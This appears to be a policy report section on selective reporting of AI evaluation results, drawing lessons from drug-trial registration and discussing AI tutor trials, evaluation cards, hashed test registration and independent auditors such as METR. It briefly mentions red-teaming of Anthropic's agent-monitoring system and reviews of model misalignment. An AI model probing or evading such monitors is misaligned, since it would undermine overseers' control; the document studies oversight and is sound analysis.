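Outsiders can run trials, though they often need the developer's help. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, in Tennessee schools. They could have measured maths scores without Khan Academy's help, but they needed its message records to find out that students hardly used the tutor.

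Data on complaints and harm are the hardest for outsiders to get. Courts, regulators and journalists see the cases people bring to them. The developer also has the support emails, the records of cancelled subscriptions and the conversations, so only the developer can count how many conversations went badly.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, which quotes the opening of the article, four anonymous sources told WIRED that the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of those who left was Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who quit in September and later joined METR.

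Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes an internal message in which Cunningham wrote that the team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The economist Aaron Chatterji led the team and reported to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control in politics and business.

Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports that OpenAI replied that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the economic research team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the company should act as a responsible leader and take charge of outcomes.

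The allegation and the reply can both be true, because a team can take on more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results. Gizmodo doesn't identify a finished study that OpenAI blocked. The staff may have been complaining about withheld results, projects they never got to start, or edits that softened what they wrote. People who resign are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with how the company treats research. But Cunningham wasn't the first to complain. When Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024, he wrote that so many people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. That sounds more like a long approval process in which any reviewer can object than an order to hide bad news.

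eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* contrasts the alleged caution with a result OpenAI did publish, that AI saves people 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek describes this as the saving for users, and Gizmodo as the saving for the average worker. The difference matters because workers who tried the product and gave up aren't users any more.

OpenAI has since published research on job losses. In a study released in April 2026, its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" of being eliminated in the near term. That is about 29 million of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* reported the figure as "just 18%" and presented the study as an answer to gloomier forecasts. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* describes the company's role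 as identifying economic changes that are already happening and sharing the data widely. The study is evidence that OpenAI will publish some unwelcome numbers about jobs, but it can't settle the dispute because the dispute is about research the public hasn't seen.

### Three trials of AI tutors

The evidence is better in education, where researchers reported several randomized trials of AI tutors in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini*, by a team at Google and its partner Fab AI, found a clear gain in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low found a small gain in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found a loss at the University of Maryland. All three measured effects in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

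| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Google's Gemini | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | The university's own assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Participants | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Who ran and published it | Google and Fab AI | Researchers at the University of Toronto and a consultancy | University of Maryland staff |
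| Funding | Support from Google.org and the Gates Foundation | A foundation, two Canadian research councils and a poverty research centre | No funder named on the title page |
| Public registration | Yes, 18 days before lessons began | Yes | None found |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD in a school year | −0.37 SD in one semester, comparing sections of the same course |

Google had a stake in the result, but the study's design made the main figure hard to exaggerate. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025) had registered maths achievement as the primary outcome in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, and Google reported that outcome. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. However, outsiders can't repeat the analysis because the AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists the data as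 closed to the public.

The announcement was more flattering than the technical report. In the announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) described the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the technical report, gives the same conversion but also includes the 95% confidence interval, which the announcement leaves out. The interval is 0.027 to 0.488 SD, or from about two months of progress to about three years on the same scale. Ghahramani also compared the 69% of students who met the target for using Gemini with the 5% typical of voluntary educational software, but teachers in Sierra Leone ran the sessions during maths lessons, so the students had little choice. Both documents do report that students who were already good at maths gained the most, the opposite of what Google hoped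 for.

In the Tennessee trial, the AI tutor, Khanmigo, may have contributed nothing to the gain. The control group kept its usual remedial lessons, often using other software, so the trial measured the effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo together. Oreopoulos and Low found the gain similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised.

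Khan Academy didn't design, run or fund the study, but its founder chose which result to emphasise. Khan wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wanted to "anchor on" 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole of the second year, which is about twice the effect for everyone assigned to the programme. He argued that the lower figures understate the benefit because about two in five students left the remedial programme during the study. The post also gives the two lower figures and acknowledges that students rarely used the AI tutor, so readers can judge his choice for themselves.

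The Maryland result is the most surprising of the three and the hardest to believe. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reported that only about 15% of students with access to the assistant used it. If the assistant had harmed only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* states that the findings held even for students who never used it. Something other than chatting with the assistant must therefore explain most of the difference. Instructors might have taught differently once they had the assistant, or the 15 instructors who got it might have been tougher graders by chance. Across all courses the loss was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement.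 Or does it?*, thought one could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low use alone, and noted that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode.

The university could have used any of these problems as a reason not to publish, but it released the result about its own product, posted a summary on its website and held off on offering the assistant more widely. The provost, who had asked for the trial, co-wrote the paper. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Jing Liu, who led the work, wanted it released alongside a more favourable study of a different tutor, to show that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". A university that builds a tool for its own students has less to lose from a bad result than a company that sells one, so this is weak evidence about what companies would do.

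### Why the three results can't show selection

The company selling the tutor found the largest benefit of the three trials, but the trials differed in almost every other way too. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, students worked with Gemini in pairs as part of lessons their teachers had planned. The Tennessee students were behind in maths and could ignore the tutor. The Maryland students were undergraduates who probably had access to ChatGPT anyway. All three results could be correct, and every developer involved could have published everything it had.

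The pattern also depends on which trials you choose. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, larger than Google's, with AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in its previous review a few months earlier, and different selections of three could support different conclusions.

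As with benchmarks, readers would need a full list of the trials a developer had started to detect selection. Such a list is particularly important for small trials. A trial as precise as the one in Sierra Leone needs an estimate of at least 0.23 SD to reach statistical significance. If a tutor's true effect were 0.10 SD, about 13% of such trials would reach that level by luck, and their estimates would average about 0.29 SD. A developer that ran eight of these trials and published only the significant ones would publish about one, with an estimate nearly three times the true effect.

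Google's reporting can be partly checked because the company and its partner register their trials. Valdes Aspillaga (2025), in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, registered a larger maths trial in India, planned for 100 classrooms and 4,150 students. Lessons were due to finish in February 2026. Google's *Powering India's Next Generation with the Science of Learning* described the trial under the heading "Proof from the classroom". It reported that students were trying to understand the material in nearly three out of four conversations. It gave no test scores, although maths achievement was the registered primary outcome.

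Selective publication would leave this kind of gap, but so would an ordinary delay in analysis. Google called its figures an "early analysis", and conversations are quicker to analyse than exams. The registry entry lists no results either, but it was last updated in January, before the lessons were due to end. Google announced its Sierra Leone result six months after data collection ended. It has promised to keep publishing as further trials finish, and Valdés Aspillaga, Khawar and Roman's *Pre-Analysis Plan* describes a later science trial in India as part of a wider set. If the Indian maths scores never appear, anyone who reads the registry will know that they are missing.

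### Developers' figures on distress and dependence

Some developers have published evidence of possible harm that nobody else could have collected. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two figures each represent about 1.2 million people and the third about 560,000.

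These estimates are based on what people wrote, so they don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened their distress. Many would have been distressed anyway, and some may have found ChatGPT helpful. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in the method could alter the figures considerably. Outsiders can't check the estimates without access to the conversations, and a figure for one period doesn't show whether the problem was growing.

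OpenAI was under pressure when it published these estimates. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they measured their chatbots' effects on children. In the same post, OpenAI also reported that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in these conversations. To announce that improvement, OpenAI had to acknowledge the problem, but it didn't have to estimate how many people were affected. Neither the lawsuit nor the regulator's order required it to publish those numbers.

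In March 2025, several months before the lawsuit, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 participants. People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way round. Still, OpenAI helped to produce and publish a finding that its heaviest users seemed worse off, and pressure from the lawsuit can't explain that disclosure.

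## What changed in medicine when trials had to be registered

Drug companies are more like AI developers than social media users are. They run formal tests on products they want to sell, many people decide how to present the results, and a bad result can cost them a great deal of money. Medicine also has a regulator with a full list of the tests behind each drug application, which nobody has for AI.

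In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and state beforehand how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it reports the results obtained with those methods and gives the agency the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. But doctors mostly read journals, and for a long time a company could report a failed trial to the FDA without telling doctors about it.

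### Seventy-four trials of antidepressants

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004 with journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. If the team couldn't find an article on a trial, they asked the company whether one existed, sending a certified letter as a last resort.

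The FDA judged a trial positive if the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome the company had named in advance. Turner and colleagues classed a trial as questionable if, for example, the drug failed on that outcome but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's view of the trial | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
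| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 positive trials (94%), but the FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

Part of the difference came from selection, because 22 of the 23 missing trials were not positive. The rest came from the 11 unsuccessful trials that journal articles presented as successes. Each article highlighted a favourable result as if it had been the main outcome. Nine left out the actual main result, and two gave it less prominence. This resembles best-of-N reporting, because the favourable result may be real but readers don't know that the researchers had several results to pick from.

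Missing trials and rewritten ones inflated the drugs' apparent success rate about equally, so a search for unpublished trials alone would have missed nearly half of the problem. If the 11 articles had described their trials as the FDA did, 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) would have been positive. The missing trials therefore raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and the rewriting raised it from 73% to 94%. Both also inflated the apparent size of the drugs' benefit by similar amounts. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in all the FDA's data, 0.37 in the FDA's data on the published trials, and 0.41 in the journals.

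A full list of trials makes it possible to calculate what share of positive and other results were published, which nobody can do for an AI developer. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, and they presented only 8% of all the others as unsuccessful.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell from the full list whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. If journal editors caused much of the bias, the comparison with AI is weaker, because no editor can reject a developer's system card as uninteresting. The researchers also left out articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished.

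The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the sample contains no trials of drugs that the agency rejected or that companies gave up on. A similar study of system cards would miss GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved after poor safety results. The journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits, but all 12 still did better than a placebo when the researchers pooled each drug's trials.

### The same comparison for newer drugs

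The rules for registering and publishing trials changed while these drugs were on the market. A public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a group of leading journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. In 2007 a federal law made registration compulsory for many trials and called for a public database of basic results.

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as unsuccessful, two were published as part of a positive article, and six were not published. The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported openly had risen from 11% to 47%. (The 11% is four of 37, because the follow-up counted the older trials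 slightly differently.) The journals now overstated the drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and by about zero if one includes only the doses that the FDA clearly approved.

The follow-up's list of trials offers weak evidence that registration helped. All 22 of the 30 trials listed with a registry number were published in a journal, but six of the eight without one were not. Among the unsuccessful trials, journals openly reported six of the eight with a number and only one of the seven without. However, five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect that drug's history more than registration. The trials without a number may also have been published less often because they were older.

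Turner and colleagues thought the new rules were probably a major reason reporting improved. But they accepted that it might have improved substantially without the rules, because antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and a lot of criticism, including in their own first study.

### Fewer successful heart trials

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Among those published from 2000 onwards, only two of 25 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

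Registration could have this effect because researchers who have publicly named their main outcome can't easily swap it for one with better results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, about half of the later trials might have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

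But since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the data can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared new drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They couldn't rule out that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing the trials.

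The outcomes used to judge treatments also changed. In the paper's lists, about 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the 25 later ones used a measurement such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is usually easier to improve than survival. This shift doesn't explain the drop in trials showing a benefit, because among those that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number that did still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

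A bigger difficulty is that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers must have registered many of them partway through, when they had probably already chosen a main outcome. Very large trials also tend to have disappointing results. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the main outcome in only 33, or 28%. Kaplan and Irvin wrote that they couldn't show that registration had caused the change.

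### Registering a study and accepting it in advance

Psychologists have tried a stricter system, the registered report, which a journal accepts before the researchers collect any data. The experiment on posting to Facebook, Instagram and X was a registered report. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

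It's hard to believe psychologists guess right 96% of the time, so selection or flexible analysis probably explains much of this gap. But researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) points out other weaknesses in the comparison. Scheel and colleagues didn't match the two groups by topic, found the ordinary papers by searching for the phrase "test the hypothesis", and counted partly supported hypotheses as positive.

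Van den Akker and colleagues paired 193 studies that researchers had registered, but that no journal had accepted in advance, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same year. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

Registration could still be useful. All 386 studies had been published, so the comparison couldn't show whether registered failures were more likely to reach a journal. It also counted nearly every result in the unregistered papers, including minor ones that researchers had little reason to manipulate. Still, registration alone made no visible difference to how often published studies succeeded, whereas registered reports differed greatly from ordinary papers. That would make sense if much of the benefit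 comes from the journal's promise to publish whatever the result.

The details that researchers register also matter. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one is statistically significant. They found that registrations often had no analysis plan, or too little detail to constrain the researchers. In the working-paper version, they reported that registered trials as a whole showed about as much p-hacking as unregistered ones, but that those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. An AI developer that registered only the name of a benchmark would still be free to choose the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts after seeing the scores.

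### Switched analyses, late results and few penalties

Even a detailed plan helps only if someone compares it with the published article. The two unsuccessful trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine that were published as a success were both registered. The article combined them and changed the planned method for handling patients who had dropped out, which produced a statistically significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned results, the benefit was 0.10 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The article did report each trial's unsuccessful result separately, starting on the fifth page of its results section.

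Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Van den Akker and colleagues left some hypotheses out of one analysis, contrary to their plan. They explained why and also reported the result of the planned analysis, so readers could see that it was almost identical.

American rules require researchers to report most trials of FDA-regulated products within a year of the trial's main completion date, but many results never appear. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026 about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or hadn't completed a quality check. The agency analysed trials that should have had results and found none for 29.6% of them. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*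 notes that the agency didn't say what period this covered.

The FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, warned that missing results could lead to "overrepresenting successes and underrepresenting failures." The antidepressant trials make that plausible, but the 29.6% figure doesn't show it, because nobody has compared the missing results with the posted ones. Some results may be missing because researchers changed jobs or ran out of money.

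The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, Clinical Leader (2026) reports, but it seldom does. By spring 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013, fewer than 20 a year, and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. After campaigners petitioned the agency, it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In their 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. The FDA has kept sending letters, including to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

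In Europe, *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that only 48% of trials had posted results within the legal time limit. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites the agency's own figure that less than 10% of the trials due to report are missing results. Both figures can be true, because a trial that posts its results a year late breaks the rule but is no longer missing results. The agency had also begun a reminder campaign by the time it published its figure.

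Bruckner, who campaigns for fuller reporting of trials, praised the agency for tracking the share of results that are missing. The agency could have counted published results instead, but that number can rise even as the missing share grows. But regulators don't seem to check what the posted documents contain, and earlier research found that some lacked basic outcome data.

### Weak comparisons in machine learning

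Machine-learning researchers have found similar problems in their own field. In 2024, McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations describing the motion of fluids. Engineers normally solve these equations with standard numerical methods, and researchers usually claim that machine learning is faster or more accurate. According to *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an article by the research organisation TAIRC, 79% of the claims to beat standard methods relied on weak baselines, meaning that machine learning was compared with a poor method.

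Suppose a new method solves an equation in one second. Its inventors compare it with an old program that takes ten seconds and report that the new method is ten times as fast. If the best standard program takes half a second, the new method is half as fast as that program. Every number in the paper is correct, and the inventors may not have known about the better program.

The review also found evidence that researchers had left out unfavourable outcomes and unsuccessful studies. But publishing every unsuccessful study wouldn't correct the exaggeration caused by weak baselines. Some of the new methods might have beaten a strong baseline too, so the 79% figure doesn't mean that 79% of the claims were false.

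Türkoğlu found a similar weakness in a 2026 sample of reports on open-weight AI models, where few developers had tested rival models under the same conditions as their own.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

The FDA has its list because a company can't sell a drug without the agency's approval. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so developers have no comparable reason to hand over every result. A public registry can partly replace such a list, but the 29.6% of trials without results suggests that many organisations will ignore a duty to report if they face little penalty for doing so.

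Registration is much easier to get around when tests are cheap to run. The newer antidepressant trials had a median of 440 patients, and a company can hardly run a trial of that size in secret, look at the result and then register it. An AI developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon. Suppose it tries 20 privately, registers the six on which its model did best, runs those again and publishes all six scores. It has followed its registered plan, but readers have seen only the best six of 20. Any proposal to register AI evaluations has to deal with these earlier private runs. CAISI largely avoided the problem in its tests of DeepSeek's model because an outsider chose the benchmarks in advance, and the developer couldn't have practised on all of them.

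Because tests cost little to run, developers also run many of them, and some are faulty. TAIRC's article argues for publishing sound negative results but not invalid ones, such as a low score caused by a bug in the scoring program. This distinction is sensible but easy to misuse, even by accident, because people look harder for bugs when a score disappoints them. Drug companies could likewise dismiss a failed trial as invalid. Turner and colleagues argued that a company that considers a trial too flawed to publish should publicly explain why. An AI developer could do the same.

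Drugs stay the same for decades, so a trial from 1990 can still guide a doctor today. An AI test result applies to one version of a model, with particular prompts, tools and safeguards, and developers may change any of these within weeks. People were using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. If developers had a year to report their results, as drug companies do, many results would arrive after most users had switched models.

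A drug trial's full plan can be published without changing how patients' bodies respond to the drug, but an AI developer may train its next model on a test's published questions, deliberately or not, and so change the result. OpenAI gave this as a reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. An AI registry would therefore need to keep some questions secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check that the developer ran the test it had registered.

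But outsiders can check some AI results, as Epoch AI did with GPQA Diamond, far more easily than a journal reader can repeat an antidepressant trial. Turner and colleagues needed the FDA's files to discover that 11 unsuccessful trials had been published as successes, and they got some of those files only because colleagues of theirs had requested them under freedom-of-information law.

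## Reporting rules for AI and what each would correct

Publishing the missing antidepressant trials would not have corrected the journal articles that misreported other trials as successes. AI results can mislead readers in even more ways, and most of the proposed rules address only one.

| Distortion | Rule that would correct it | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished tests | A full test list, or registration before each test | Try the tests privately first, or run fewer |
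| Lucky scores | Publish the number of variants and runs, then re-test the chosen model | Train the model towards a known test |
| Flattering conditions | Fixed settings, and results with and without safeguards | Pick tests that suit the fixed settings |
| Hidden incidents | Report incidents within a deadline | Avoid looking for them, or classify them as something else |
| Hidden removals | A statement about redactions from someone who has read the full text | Refuse access to outsiders |

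### Registering a test without revealing it

A full test list would name every evaluation a developer ran on a model, give its date, and show whether the developer published the result. The disclosure models suggest that such a list would help even without the scores. If developers registered each test when they planned it, the list would build up as they went.

Publishing the plan can spoil the test, though. Rivals may learn what the developer is working on, and questions that appear online can end up in a model's training data. A cryptographic hash gets round this. A hash function is a standard procedure that turns any document into a short code. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to get from the code back to the document. A developer could register a test privately in four steps:

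1. It writes down the benchmark, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the score that will count. It adds a long random number, so that nobody can find the plan by hashing likely guesses.
2. It hashes the document and publishes the code in a dated public register.
3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can hash them again and check that the code matches.

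A developer could register 20 plans this way and reveal only the six that went well. The rule should therefore require the developer to reveal every plan by a fixed date or explain why not. Readers could check for missing plans because they would see all 20 codes in the register.

Hashing doesn't stop developers from doing private trial runs before they register. One remedy is to make them register before the model finishes training, although they could still practise on an earlier version. Another is to have an outsider pick the tests, as CAISI did for DeepSeek's model. A third is to have an independent auditor search the developer's computing records for unregistered runs, which requires access to the company's internal systems.

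*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed recent proposal on reporting. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on AI testing and interviewed 12 people who run tests, build AI systems or work on policy. Their framework for a complete report covers registration, pilot runs and a log of every run, but the cards include only what is likely to appear in published documents and leave plans and pilot runs to linked registries. Reuel and colleagues reasoned that developers would not adopt a system that required forms about things they had never published. That is realistic, but it means that while a card can show what is missing from a published result, it can't reveal a test the developer never mentioned.

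### Settings, runs and safeguards

The cards are more useful for identifying scores obtained under flattering conditions. They label each score at up to five levels, from the family of benchmarks down to the specific subset and scoring rule. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH refers to its accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family. Knowing this, readers can avoid comparing the score with another model's score on a different part.

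Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. Some developers may have given the settings in a document that the underlying databases didn't capture, so the developers' true figure may be above zero.

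Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers usually can't check a score against a second one. When several organisations had reported on the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold 51.9% of the time. Fixed settings would show how much of this disagreement comes from the test conditions.

To let readers correct for lucky scores, the developer needs to publish how many runs or variants it tried and how widely their scores varied. Suppose it reports 74 as the best of ten runs of one model, with a standard deviation of 2. A reader can subtract about 3 points for luck and estimate a typical run at 71. If the ten scores came from different versions of the model, subtracting 3 points would be too much, because part of the best version's lead is real. Running the chosen model again corrects for luck in both cases, provided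 the developer commits in advance to publishing the new score.

Reporting rules for safety tests have to cover safeguards as well as settings. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, covers how a test relates to a real threat, how its makers built and scored it, and how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform its best. It also covers the results, how well people do on the same test, and how the developer reached its conclusion. That last item addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint about unexplained conclusions. Following the standard should let readers tell whether a model scored low because it lacked knowledge or because it refused to answer. The standard covers only how developers describe tests, so it can't force them to run one.

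A developer can also satisfy a weak reporting rule with very little information. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. They found that 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety, but the safety sections often contained only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer tested it or what went wrong. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving the cards. A rule that required only a safety section would change little, since three-quarters of the models already have one.

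### Giving outsiders access to the private record

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, with roughly the access of the company's own risk staff, so that they can check what the company withholds. There have been two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

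The paper recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every three months. The developer would give evaluators any information they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would state whether each redaction affects the report's conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body.

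The paper focuses on how companies monitor their agents, what they allow the agents to do, and whether the models are aligned. But an evaluator with this access could also compare the developer's public test list with its internal records, which would reveal the private trial runs that registration misses. No outsider has yet published such a comparison.

METR's terms with developers have changed quickly. For its report on four companies in early 2026, the companies approved which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. METR sent them a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval. It also offered a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. If so, a company that disliked its results could have left, and readers would have seen only the companies that stayed.

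On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of Anthropic's section on misalignment under stricter terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto it. For the 5 November assessment of faster research, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic announced better terms in mid-October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. These include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The November assessment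 still came out under the broader right to redact, so it is too early to tell how much the new terms will change.

Even a good redaction statement leaves out some of what happened. In the report on four companies, METR called it a "subjective judgment call" whether removed material was relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies had removed some interesting supporting detail, and METR had not changed its summary statement. A list of the removals is more informative. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed three: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none had affected the conclusions.

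*How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes an internal policy against using non-public information to comment on AI companies, so METR's staff can't informally disclose what a report leaves out. Companies would be unlikely to give evaluators access without such a rule, but it makes the negotiated report the public's only way to learn what an evaluator saw.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

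SE Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands. METR refused cash from AI companies but accepted free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Some of its funding also came indirectly from Anthropic investors. Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

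METR has some safeguards against conflicts of interest. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it takes no payment for its assessments and uses the free access for evaluations, research and engineering. Donations fund METR, and under its conflict-of-interest policy it discloses in its reports any conflict it can't remove. It has also published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, such as criticism of the company's monitoring.

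That record is evidence of independence, but it contains only what METR chose and was allowed to publish, so it has the same weakness as a developer's system card. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced the design of its report on the four companies, including the silent exit.

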